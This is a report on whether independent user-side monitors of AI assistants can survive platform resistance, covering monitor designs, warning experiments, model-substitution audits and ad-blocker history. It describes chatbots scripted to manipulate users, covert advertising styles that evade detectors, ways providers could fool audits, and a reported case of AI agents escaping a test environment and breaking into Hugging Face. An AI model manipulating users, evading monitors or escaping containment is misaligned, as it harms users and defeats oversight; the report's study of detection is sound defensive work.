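# Can independent user-side monitors of commercial AI assistants survive platform resistance?

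## What a user-side monitor is and what it needs to survive

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on the computers of the company that offers it, its provider. The user usually can't find out which model wrote an answer, what standing instructions the provider gave that model, or which websites it read or skipped. A user-side monitor is a tool that recovers some of this information or checks the answer itself. The user chooses the tool, someone other than the provider makes it, and its findings go to the user.

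Such tools attract interest because AI providers have a conflict of interest. Providers gain when people use their assistants often and for long stretches, and Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Nudges* that this aim may not always match users' welfare. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this concern in *AISPA*. They examined 3,249 instructions that developers had written into 88 commercial AI products and judged that roughly 40% of the products contained at least one instruction against users' interests, such as an order never to admit to being an AI. Nearly all the products also contained instructions that protect users. A user who sees only the assistant's answer cannot tell which kind of instruction shaped it.

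A monitor relies on products and services that other companies control. It needs the provider's web page or app, a browser or phone that lets it run, and usually an extension store, where a browser maker distributes add-on programs and removes those that break its rules. Google offers Gemini, makes Chrome and runs the Chrome Web Store, so it fills all three roles. Whether a monitor can last when such companies don't want it depends first on what kind of tool it is and where it gets its information.

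### Tools that look similar

Providers check their assistants too. Their safety filters can refuse a request, block an answer or pass a sensitive message to a more cautious model. Because these filters run inside the system, they can act before the user reads anything. But the provider decides which risks count, and Elangovan and colleagues point out that a filter may work without showing the user the risk.

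Some outside auditors work at the provider's invitation and may get more access than any user has, but on the provider's conditions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and were limited to seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The maker of a user-side monitor knows far less about the system's internals, but the provider does not set the questions.

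An employer may also install software that records what staff type into ChatGPT. Its code can be almost identical to a user-side monitor's, and the same extension could serve either purpose. The two differ in who chose the tool and who receives its reports.

### Four designs

Many monitors are browser extensions, small programs that a user adds to a browser. Google's *Content scripts*, part of the documentation for Chrome, explains that an extension declares which web addresses it applies to, and Chrome runs a piece of its code, called a content script, inside every matching page the user opens. The script can read and change the page's contents and pass what it finds to the rest of the extension, without the website's cooperation.

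A local reader is a monitor that reads and analyses the assistant's replies on the user's device. FanoutFox, a free Chrome extension for ChatGPT, works this way. Its maker, Suganthan, explains in *ChatGPT Changed How It Picks Sources* that the extension lists the searches ChatGPT ran before it answered, the sources it found, and the pages that supported a claim but got no visible citation. Suganthan wrote the extension for marketers who want to know why a rival's page was cited instead of theirs, but other users can use the same list to see what an answer left out.

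A remote reader also reads the replies on the user's device but sends them to its maker's server for analysis. The Safety Nudges extension, which Elangovan and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, waits until a ChatGPT or Claude reply has stopped changing for 1.5 seconds. It then copies the latest exchange and a limited amount of earlier conversation from the page and sends them through a relay to an AI model from a different company. By default, a Claude model checks ChatGPT and an OpenAI model checks Claude. The checking model looks for fourteen kinds of problem, including invented facts, overconfidence and flattery, and the extension shows the result in a small label under the reply. This gives the user a second opinion from a competitor, but running the monitor requires buying model access from the companies being monitored.

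A tester sends the assistant its own questions and compares the answers, without using the user's conversations. It can do this through an ordinary account or through an API, an official channel through which one program sends requests to another. API access normally requires a key that the provider issues and can revoke. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford (2026) put identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five times by each route. They released their program so that others could monitor the same chat pages.

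The fourth design, the record pool, gathers conversations or logs donated by many users to find patterns across them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI, and kept 145 after removing very short chats and role-play with no link to the user's real identity. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), researchers wrote a Chrome extension that saved a user's Character.AI history as a file on their own device, which they could then upload. Like the Stanford tester, both are research projects whose findings reach users only through publication. A pool that reported back to its donors would be a fuller example of a user-side monitor.

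### One reply, from the server to the screen

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for the best lawn mower. Wang and colleagues divide what happens next into nine layers, most of them on the provider's side. The provider's system picks a model based on the account, its subscription and any experiment it belongs to, then adds hidden instructions, called the system prompt, to the question. The model works through the problem and may search the web, and further software can filter or reformat the result. The result reaches the browser only after these steps, and the page turns it into text, links and product cards. The four designs have to work from what the browser receives and displays.

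| | Local reader | Remote reader | Tester | Record pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the screen | Yes | Yes | For its own questions | For donated chats |
| Data that reaches the browser but not the screen | Yes, while the provider sends it | Only if it collects more than the visible text | On the chat page; an API returns different data | Only if the donated file includes it |
| Hidden instructions | No | No | Indirect clues from behaviour | Indirect clues from behaviour |
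| Reasoning the provider does not send | No | No | No | No |
| Other users' answers | No | Only those of its own users | Imitates them with several accounts | Donors' answers only |

A case from September 2025 shows why the second row matters. Users who looked at the data behind their ChatGPT replies found the name of a model they had not picked, "gpt-5-chat-safety". Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. The request "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the chosen model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" (Nexus being the user's name for the chatbot) was sent to the other. Two requests are weak evidence about the rule behind the switch, and Lex's charge of deception is open to dispute, since OpenAI had announced such routing for "acute distress" weeks earlier. But Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT,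 confirmed the switching in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, and added that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder reported that users otherwise got no notice.

Hidden instructions are harder for a monitor to see. Suganthan found that ChatGPT conversations carried two system messages that the page does not display. OpenAI removes their text on its servers, so both reached the browser empty. One has a name that refers to sources and filters, and Suganthan thinks it explains why ChatGPT's searches often ended with the word "official". That is a reasonable guess, but other causes could produce the same pattern. Lin and colleagues grant that there is a legitimate reason for keeping instructions secret, since secrecy makes them harder to subvert.

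When a transcript omits the assistant's reasoning, a checker could mistake a well-sourced statement for an invention. Elangovan and colleagues had to remind their checking model that a chatbot may have used search results or memories absent from the transcript. Outside tools also can't access a commercial model's internal activity, which is a handicap for some questions. In experiments on four openly available models, Goyal and colleagues found that the first layer of access to a model's internals was crucial for detecting lies.

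Suganthan compared accounts in Italy, Germany and the United Arab Emirates and found that ChatGPT appeared to fetch its sources differently in each. A reader on one device can't see other users' answers, so it would report what it sees as if it applied to everyone. A tester can use several accounts, but testing through the API is cheaper and more orderly. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that people who use chatbots never interact with the API. Wang and colleagues found that answers through the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than answers from the chat page. On a test of flattery where a higher score means less of it, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% on the chat page, so a tester that relied on the API alone would have understated how much the model flatters people on the chat page. Adding publicly circulating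 versions of the hidden instructions to the API requests hardly changed the accuracy gap. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), ChatGPT's product advice also drew on different sources, with more manufacturers' sites through the API and more technology publishers through the chat page.

Record pools contain the responses real people received, and they can reveal patterns that no single user would notice. The Wall Street Journal reviewed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional or false claims to people who seemed to believe them, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. But donors select themselves. The 237 people who gave their logs for *The Rise of AI Companions* were more often single, had used the chatbot for longer and confided in it more than those who declined.

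### When the assistant leaves the web page

Everything so far assumes a browser on a computer, where extensions have the widest reach. Content scripts run in web pages, not in phone apps. EverythingThreads' *LiveScope*, a commercial remote reader that labels each answer as reliable, somewhat reliable or not reliable, covers five assistants "in Chrome on a computer, not on phones". Some phone browsers accept extensions, but these work only on pages opened in that browser. Android also lets users permit accessibility tools, typically screen readers for blind people, to read text in other apps. A monitor could use that permission, but Google would then control its access.

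Testers have less trouble with phone apps. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, questioned Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus inside the Amazon app and compared it with a copy they had built on an OpenAI model. The copy is easier to question by program, but users interact with Rufus itself.

Browser makers have also begun to build assistants into the browser itself. Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* refers to a side panel or floating chat box, which looks to the user much like another web page but has powers that web pages lack. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini's camera, mic, and file access* (2026) describes a flaw that let an ordinary extension put its own code into the panel and so reach files, screenshots, camera and microphone. An update in January 2026 fixed the flaw. This was good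 for users, but it also closed a route that a monitor could have used to enter the panel. An extension that used the same method to flag bad answers would be hard to tell from an attack.

A user-side monitor has almost nothing to read on a voice device without a screen. It would have to record the sound in the room, which raises privacy problems, or wait for whatever transcript the provider puts in the user's account.

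Some AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks with other software, run their control program on the user's own machine and call a remote model only for decisions. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) describes a local monitor for such agents. The monitor inspects data as the agent sends it to outside services, compares the traffic with the relevant privacy policy and can block sensitive items such as social security numbers. This lets it check what the agent does as well as what it says, but it loses access to the agent's actions if the provider moves the control program to its own servers.

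### How companies can resist

The simplest way for a provider to disrupt a monitor is to change the page. Safety Nudges needs separate code for ChatGPT and Claude to recognise where a message begins and ends, so a redesign can stop it from working. A provider can also stop sending data that the page does not need. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI deleted the field that Suganthan had used to work out which company fetched each source for ChatGPT. In August, as Suganthan later found, it also replaced the format of the search requests. OpenAI was altering many parts of the system at the time, and some alterations exposed more data than before, so neither change seems to have been aimed at monitors. The maker of a monitor has to make the same repairs whatever the motive. A page can also look for extensions, because its own code can read some of the files that an extension makes available to its content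 script.

Account suspensions affect testers most, because their traffic looks automated. Wang and colleagues limited their traffic to 150 questions in three hours and paused for two hours after any rate limit, partly to avoid triggering bot detection. Someone with a reader installed risks losing a personal account and its history.

A provider can suspend a user's account for breaching the terms of service, the contract the user accepts with the provider. Wang and colleagues warn that such terms may restrict browser automation even for research. A provider can go further and sue the monitor's maker for breach of contract or under a law such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which forbids access to a computer without authorization. A small maker may give up at the first lawyer's letter, long before a judge considers the case.

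A browser maker can remove a monitor from its store. Ordinary store review also delays updates. Suganthan offers a manual download of FanoutFox because the store version runs a few days behind, and a format change can leave users with a broken tool during that time. Finally, a platform can move the assistant into an app, a privileged panel or a device that extensions cannot access.

Platforms can have honest reasons for several of these moves. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines find shared ChatGPT conversations, after thousands appeared on Google, some with details that could identify people. This protected users' privacy but also removed one way for outsiders to find conversations to study. Because the motives for such moves are often mixed and seldom public, a test of whether monitors survive resistance has to be based on the moves' effects.

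### Five conditions of survival

To survive, a monitor must stay useful to its users through changes its maker does not control. It needs a way to observe what the assistant does, a way to reach users, legal safety, funding and users' trust. It can fail if it lacks any one of these.

A user-side monitor needs access to enough data to detect what it promises to detect. A tool that promises to catch flattery can work from the text on the screen, but one that promises to reveal a change of model needs data that the provider may stop sending.

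Distribution means that ordinary people can find the tool, install it and receive repairs in time. In November 2026, the Chrome Web Store showed five users for LiveScope and two for AI4Context's *Monitor your AI 1.0.0*, a simpler extension that logs the browser's connections to an assistant without reading the replies. These two listings don't cover every monitor, but ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users. A monitor can avoid all resistance if it is too small for anyone to notice, but it then protects almost nobody.

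For a monitor to be legally safe, its maker must be able to afford the risk of a lawsuit, and its users must be willing to risk having their accounts banned. The maker doesn't need a case that would win in court.

A monitor needs funding for repairs after every format change and, in a remote reader, for the analysis of each reply. EverythingThreads charges £9.99 or £29.99 a month for its fuller plans. Larger sums may come from brands. *Commercial Intent in Human-AI Conversations* (2026) counts 725,219 conversation records in a collection from the company Aiso. In a disclosure in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), Aiso's founder states that the company helps brands measure and improve their visibility in AI answers, and that the records are de-identified and consent-based. The paying customer is still the brand, whose interest in an AI's shopping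 advice differs from the shopper's.

Trust is hard to combine with the other conditions, because a monitor reads conversations that people may show to nobody else. LiveScope sends each answer and the question before it to its maker's service. The maker says the service strips out names and phone numbers and keeps only the results, but users have to trust that claim. Monitor your AI requires much less trust, because it records the time, web address, type and status of each connection but not the text, and keeps the log on the user's device. Without the text, however, it could not tell a false answer from a true one.

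## Experiments on whether monitors protect the people who use them

A monitor that meets all five conditions may still fail to protect its users. Its warnings can be wrong, and users can ignore correct ones. In two 2026 experiments, people talked to a manipulative chatbot, and some of them saw warnings during the conversation. Other researchers have tested detectors without users.

### Warnings during the conversation

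*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat window. After each exchange, a second AI model, called a classifier, receives the user's message and the chatbot's reply. It checks the reply for flattery, favouritism towards a brand, claims to human feelings or memories, topics slipped in without the user's asking, and harmful advice. If it finds any of these, the dog barks and the user sees a short prompt to reconsider the reply. The classifier ran on the researchers' server, which makes the prototype a remote reader. The researchers chose it from nine models that anyone can download, so that a smaller one might later run on the user's own device.

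The 150 participants, all in the United States, used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and then research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies followed instructions to manipulate, and participants made a choice after each of those ten. In one of these replies, the chatbot praised a hotel that had a lower rating and a higher price than the alternative. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 30.

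| What the group received | Followed the manipulative advice |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 71.7% |
| A briefing on manipulation before the tasks | 60.0% |
| The briefing, plus an exercise in writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warnings during the chat that the user could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings during the chat that required a written response | 63.0% |

Dismissible warnings made a statistically significant difference compared with no monitor, but warnings that required a written response did not. In the hotel choice, 50% of the people without a monitor took the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible warnings. The researchers had expected the warnings that required a response to work best, because forced reflection had helped in some earlier studies of single decisions. Requiring a response may even have made the warning less effective, but the difference between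 the two kinds of warning was too small to be sure with groups of this size.

Participants could also flag any message they thought manipulative, but 80% of them flagged none of the scripted ones. Warnings didn't significantly increase flagging. People who saw the dismissible warnings chose differently without reporting more manipulation. The researchers had named flagging in advance as their main outcome and compliance as a secondary one, so the good result comes from a secondary measure and only 60 people.

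The dog also barked at about four harmless replies per person. The compliance figure covers only the choices that the chatbot tried to steer, so someone who had become suspicious of everything the chatbot suggested would count as well protected. Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that a monitor that changes people's choices without their noticing is a second layer of persuasion, and they want independent audits of monitors as well as chatbots.

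### A detector with inside knowledge

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which found a larger effect. The 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics, such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. Before and after the conversation, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how true a related statement was.

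After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, the interface, DISARM, put a tag under every manipulative reply. Users who opened the tag saw the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 participants used the same chatbot without DISARM. Their beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 3.3 points for DISARM's users, or 78% less. DISARM's users also rated the chatbot's intentions lower, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. Yet about 40% of the messages DISARM's users sent contained no resistance.

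DISARM had information that no outside monitor would have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that named the tactic it would use and the hidden aim it would serve, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. The researchers chose this design to measure the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of a detector. They also tried working without the plan, with two researchers and an AI classifier labelling 100 replies from the text alone. On the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two researchers' agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49. The classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, and the team dropped it.

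The 78% is therefore the effect of nearly perfect information, and a real monitor might not achieve it. AI Watchdog's classifier did much better from text alone, probably because its task was easier. Flattery and invented memories show in the wording of a reply, and two people who labelled a sample of AI Watchdog's conversations reached an agreement of 0.78 (kappa). DISARM's labels required judging motive, and the same sentence can have an honest or a dishonest motive.

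It is also unclear how much of DISARM's effect came from its detailed labels, because everyone who used it also saw the general notice and no group saw the notice alone. If the notice caused most of the effect, even a poor detector would have protected people from this chatbot. It would also have made them distrust an honest chatbot, a harm the experiment could not measure because every participant talked to a manipulative one.

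### Advertising inside the reply

Accurate labels may not be enough to protect users either. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked those titles high, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. Another group received a warning at the start and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted title, but 55.5% still chose one, which was not a significant reduction.

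Those labels were always correct, so a monitor with perfect detection could achieve just as little if it only attached labels. AI Watchdog's warnings may have worked better because they appeared at the moment of the attempt and included a question about that particular reply, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

Advertisements in ChatGPT and Copilot are currently labelled and appear below the answer, according to Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI*, and existing ad blockers can hide the ones in ChatGPT. If an advertisement were written into the answer itself, there would be no separate box to hide, and a monitor would have to recognise it from the wording. Researchers have had to make their own examples to study this. For *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024), they collected real answers from Copilot and YouChat, another AI search service,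 and used GPT-4 to insert advertisements into some of them.

In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained seven detectors on a later collection of 44,727 answers, 13,996 of which contained an inserted advertisement. To imitate an advertiser trying to evade detection, they then had newer AI models rewrite the advertisements in four styles, which were either open or covert and appealed either to emotion or to reason. Covert advertisements with a rational appeal, such as a passing mention of a product with a sensible reason to buy it, were the hardest to catch.

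The best detector, which judges each word separately, still found 98.9% of them. A random forest, a much simpler program that could run on an ordinary laptop or phone, found 91.4% of the original advertisements but only 43.0% of these. This is a problem for a reader that runs on the user's device, because a stronger detector may need a server. Even the best detector correctly marked only about 69% of the product names, advertisers and promotional phrases in the hardest set, so it could warn about an advertisement more reliably than it could remove one.

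Ines Zelch, one of the researchers, points out in the Adblock Plus report that all these results come from artificial advertisements. Real ones may look different. Some proposed systems would let advertisers bid to influence each next word, which could bias a whole answer without inserting a separate passage. Zelch also describes a chatbot that influences people over weeks or months without naming a product.

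When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to hide its intentions, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. If detectors pushed advertisers towards concealment, even the advertisements that the detectors missed might sway users less often. But 40.7% is still nearly twice the share who chose a sponsored book when using the search page.

### Checking which model answers

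A provider can also mislead its customers about the product itself, by advertising one model and running a cheaper one, and a tester can look for this. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed such a test for models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama. The tester runs a genuine copy of the model and compares it with the one behind the API:

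1. The tester sends the API 100 ordinary questions and collects one answer to each.
2. It puts each question to the genuine copy 100 times.
3. It scores every answer by how unusual the wording is for the genuine copy. At each point in a text, the copy ranks all possible next tokens (words or parts of words) from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
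4. For each question, it finds the position of the API's answer among the copy's 100 scores. If the API's score is higher than 63 of them, the position is 0.63. A random draw settles ties.

If the API runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is just one more sample from the same source. It is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so the 100 positions should spread out evenly. If the API runs something else, they tend to bunch together. To measure this, the tester sorts the *n* positions from smallest, r₍₁₎, to largest, r₍ₙ₎, and compares each with the value it would have if the spacing were perfectly even:

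ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

The sum runs from i = 1 to n, and a large ω² means an uneven spread. The tester reports a mismatch if a matching model would produce an ω² that large less than 5% of the time.

The method takes its questions from real conversations and sends each one to the API only once, which makes it harder for a dishonest company to recognise the test and send it to the genuine model. In trials, the method reliably detected hidden instructions that removed a model's safety limits. It had mixed success detecting copies that stored the model's numbers in 4 bits each to save money, and it almost always missed 8-bit copies of two of the three models.

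A mismatch doesn't prove fraud. An older test that Zhu and colleagues ran for comparison flagged one commercial service in every trial because each answer was missing a space at the start.

The method can't check ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because outsiders have no genuine copy of their models. Outsiders can still test whether such a model has changed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts where two words are tied as the most likely first word of the response. With the API's randomness setting at its minimum, an unchanged model sometimes starts with one word and sometimes with the other. A slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that it starts with only one of them.

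One study checked 53 API services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a company's public announcement. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year per service, so funding is not the obstacle. But the method can detect only that a service changed, not what changed or whether users are worse off. It also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester never received the model's first word. And it needs control over the randomness setting, which chat pages don't normally offer.

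Unannounced changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 API services over more than four months and calls such changes pervasive. The method needs the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which only some APIs return.

Providers have ways to defeat these tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that swaps the model for only a random share of requests, uses the genuine model for well-known test questions, or returns less information. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes checking for substitution in the reasoning summaries that some services send with their answers. This could help with closed models, but only while the provider keeps sending the summaries.

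The strongest evidence of actual substitution concerns unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 services from three companies that resell access to well-known models, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues stress that these checks give only probable answers and can't establish what a reseller intended. When they tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, they used the company's official service for comparison, so their results are not evidence against those companies.

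### How many warnings are right

A monitor can look accurate in a test and still give mostly false warnings in use if manipulative replies are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, and that a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would give 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its warnings would be right. If 200 of the 1,000 replies were manipulative, 82% of its warnings would be right.

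In the AI Watchdog experiment, more than a third of the replies followed a manipulative script, and about two thirds of the dismissible warnings were right. The table shows what would happen if detectors kept the error rates from their tests but only 20 in 1,000 replies warranted a warning, a far lower share than in laboratory tests.

| Detector | Share caught | Harmless replies flagged | Correct warnings | False warnings | Warnings that are right |
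|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| AI Watchdog, from Poonsiriwong and colleagues | 87% | 23% | 17 | 222 | 7% |
| Random forest on the hardest advertisements, from Heineking and colleagues | 43% | 5% | 9 | 52 | 14% |
| Best detector on the same advertisements | 99% | 0.2% | 20 | 2 | 90% |

When a monitor checks every reply, avoiding false alarms on harmless replies matters more than catching a few more problems. The best advertising detector achieves a low false-alarm rate, at least on artificial data. General manipulation is harder to define than advertising, and AI Watchdog's classifier is far from achieving a rate that low.

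Nobody knows the true share of manipulative replies. In the AI Watchdog conversations where GPT-4o was instructed only to be helpful, each of the two human reviewers judged 2 of 99 replies manipulative, which is close to the 2% assumed here. Roughly half of the test conversations in DarkBench, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, showed such behaviour. If ordinary flattery counts, a monitor may have many replies to flag, but its users may not want to be told about all of them.

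Repeated tests of a provider have a similar problem. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run once a day, would wrongly flag an honest company about 18 times a year. Chauvin and colleagues reduced this risk by counting a change only if it lasted at least four days. A small maker that publishes accusations would need a similar safeguard, because a false accusation could make its users distrust it and put it at legal risk.

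### Months of ordinary use

Both experiments with warnings took each participant 40 minutes or less, so neither could show whether people would still notice a barking dog or a tag after three months. People tend to stop noticing security warnings they see repeatedly, and the same seems likely here if most of the warnings are false. Some users might instead stop trusting good advice. The experiments also couldn't show which reaction is more common, or how many people would remove the monitor.

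The choices were also artificial, since nobody paid for the Paris hotel or stayed in it. People spending their own money might check the ratings without any help, in which case the monitor would help them less. Each scripted manipulation led directly to a choice, whereas a real assistant could shift someone's habits through hundreds of replies that look harmless individually. A monitor that judges each reply separately would miss that. DISARM's participants had to send at least seven messages, so the study couldn't count people who would have closed the chat after a warning, which may be the best response.

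Researchers assigned the monitors in these experiments, but in ordinary life people have to find one themselves. In the AI Watchdog study, people who trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to follow the manipulative advice. They may also be the least likely to install a tool that checks the AI's advice. If so, the average benefit in a laboratory could be larger than the benefit to people who choose to use a monitor.

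Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest running AI Watchdog as a browser extension in people's own conversations, where the manipulation would be unscripted and the decisions real. So far they have run it only beside a chatbot on a page they controlled. In a field trial the page would belong to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the extension would have to keep working through any redesign during the trial.

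## Measurements of ad blocking, from websites to ChatGPT

Ad blockers are the closest precedent for a monitor that has to keep working through redesigns. Most are browser extensions that change pages against the owners' wishes, and they have lasted about two decades. *Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos) cites an estimate that 31.5% of internet users have one. Researchers have measured how well blockers work against websites and after Google's changes to Chrome. Since February 2026, blockers have also had to deal with ads in ChatGPT.

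### How an ad blocker works

An ad blocker relies on filter lists, public sets of rules that determine which requests it stops and which parts of a page it hides. EasyList covers ads, and EasyPrivacy covers trackers, the scripts that follow people from site to site. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Local Frames*, describe four techniques:

1. The blocker stops requests. When a user opens a page, the browser requests text, pictures and scripts, often from several companies. The blocker compares each request with its lists and cancels any that match, so the ad never arrives.
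2. It replaces scripts. Some pages break if an advertising script is missing, so the blocker supplies a harmless copy with the functions the page expects.
3. It runs small scripts of its own, called scriptlets, inside the page. These can delete tracking cookies or disguise the blocker.
4. It hides whatever is left. An ad that arrives as part of the page involves no separate request to stop. A rule such as `##.sponsored-card` hides every element that the page's code names "sponsored-card".

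Many rules apply only under certain conditions. In August 2024, 2,294 EasyList rules depended on whether a request went to a third party, meaning a site other than the one the user had opened. Such conditions let a blocker stop a company's trackers on other sites without breaking the company's own site.

Volunteers keep the lists up to date. The maintainers of uBlock Origin, a popular free blocker, ask anyone reporting a problem with its lists to switch off other extensions, check again and attach technical details. They prefer to make repairs in EasyList, which other blockers also use, so one person's report can lead to a repair for millions of users. They keep their own lists for harder cases, such as scripts that detect blockers or put removed ads back.

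### How websites fight back

A website can detect an ad blocker with bait, such as a file that looks like an advertising script. If the file doesn't load, the visitor probably has a blocker, and the site can refuse to show the page or ask the visitor to turn the blocker off. Ukani and colleagues cite studies whose estimates of the share of sites taking such measures range from 0.7% to 30.5%.

A site can also disguise its ads. One analysis of 10,000 websites in 2020 found 1,612 cases where a blocked script had moved to a new domain. Other sites serve ads from their own domain or mix advertising code into a script that the page needs. Blocking that script would break the page, so the blocker has to hide the ad instead. In 2016, researchers designed a system that randomly changes web addresses and element names so that a blocker's fixed rules no longer match, but it is unclear whether any site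 uses it.

In 2023 YouTube went further than most sites and began showing people with ad blockers a notice asking them to allow ads or pay for YouTube Premium. It stopped playing videos for some who did neither. Volunteers updated their filter lists, then updated them again when YouTube changed its scripts, sometimes on the same day. In 2024 the developer of SponsorBlock, an extension that skips sponsored parts of videos, reported that YouTube was testing a way to join ads to the video on its own servers. The browser would then receive a single stream, with no separate ad request for a blocker to stop.

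### The case that users have the advantage

Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *The Future of Ad Blocking*, disputed many people's expectation that this contest would escalate indefinitely. They modelled it as a system with four states and six possible moves between them, each a technique available to publishers or blockers. They argued that this model was complete, which would let them reason about how the contest might end. In a summary of the work, Princeton CITP's *The future of ad blocking*, the team concluded that browser architecture creates "an inherent asymmetry that favors users and ad blockers".

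The technical part of the argument is that a browser gives an extension more power than it gives the page. The extension can inspect the page and control what the page's scripts find when they look for a blocker. Storey and colleagues borrowed techniques for this from rootkits, malicious programs that hide by changing the information the rest of the computer returns.

Laws and the advertising industry's own rules require ads to be recognisable to people. Even if a site keeps renaming its scripts, visitors must still be able to tell which parts are ads, and a program can look for the same signs. The team built prototypes of three techniques, which blocked ads and avoided detection. They did not claim that their blocker was unbeatable, and expected the outcome to depend on both technology and law.

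Later research found a weakness in recognising ads by their appearance. Researchers altered ads and the small logos that identify them, and fooled seven ad detectors every time. They also showed how one user's altered post could make a blocker remove another person's ordinary post. Filter lists, whose rules depend on the page's code, remain the main method of ad blocking.

Storey and colleagues are right that extensions have more power than pages, but this technical advantage also depends on the browser maker, which grants it and can reduce it. Google makes the most widely used browser and earns most of its revenue from advertising, so its changes to Chrome are a hard test of the argument.

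### What Manifest V3 changed

Google announced Manifest V3, its new rules for building Chrome extensions, in November 2018. In late 2024 it told developers it intended to finish phasing out Manifest V2 by July 2025. Under V2, Chrome passed each request to an ad blocker, whose code decided whether to stop it. Under V3, the ad blocker gives Chrome its blocking rules in advance, and Chrome applies them.

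Lukic and Papadopoulos put the limit at 30,000 rules per extension, less than half the number in EasyList, and 330,000 across all extensions in a browser. V3 also shuts down an extension's background program after 30 seconds of inactivity and clears its memory. A blocker that restarts slowly could miss the request that triggered the restart.

Google gave security, privacy and speed as its reasons for the new rules. Some extensions had stolen users' data or inserted ads, and the rules give such extensions less power over a user's traffic. Blocker makers and many users suspected that Google wanted to protect its advertising revenue. Lukic and Papadopoulos say outsiders can't establish the motive, so they measured the effect of the rules.

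In May 2025 they set up ten copies of Chrome to open the same website at about the same time. One copy had no blocker. Four had the V2 versions of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin, and four had the V3 versions, including uBlock Origin Lite, which replaces uBlock Origin under the new rules. The tenth ran all four V3 blockers together.

Each copy accepted cookies, reloaded the page and scrolled down it while other extensions counted ad spaces and recorded requests to known trackers. The researchers calculated how many were blocked by subtracting the counts in each copy with a blocker from those in the copy without one. They repeated the test five times on 924 popular websites that carry ads.

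| Blocker | Change in ads blocked per site, V2 to V3 | Change in trackers blocked per site, V2 to V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adblock Plus | −0.15 | +1.91 |
| AdGuard | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Stands | 0.00 | +5.19 |
| uBlock Origin | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| All four, on average | −0.04 | +1.78 |

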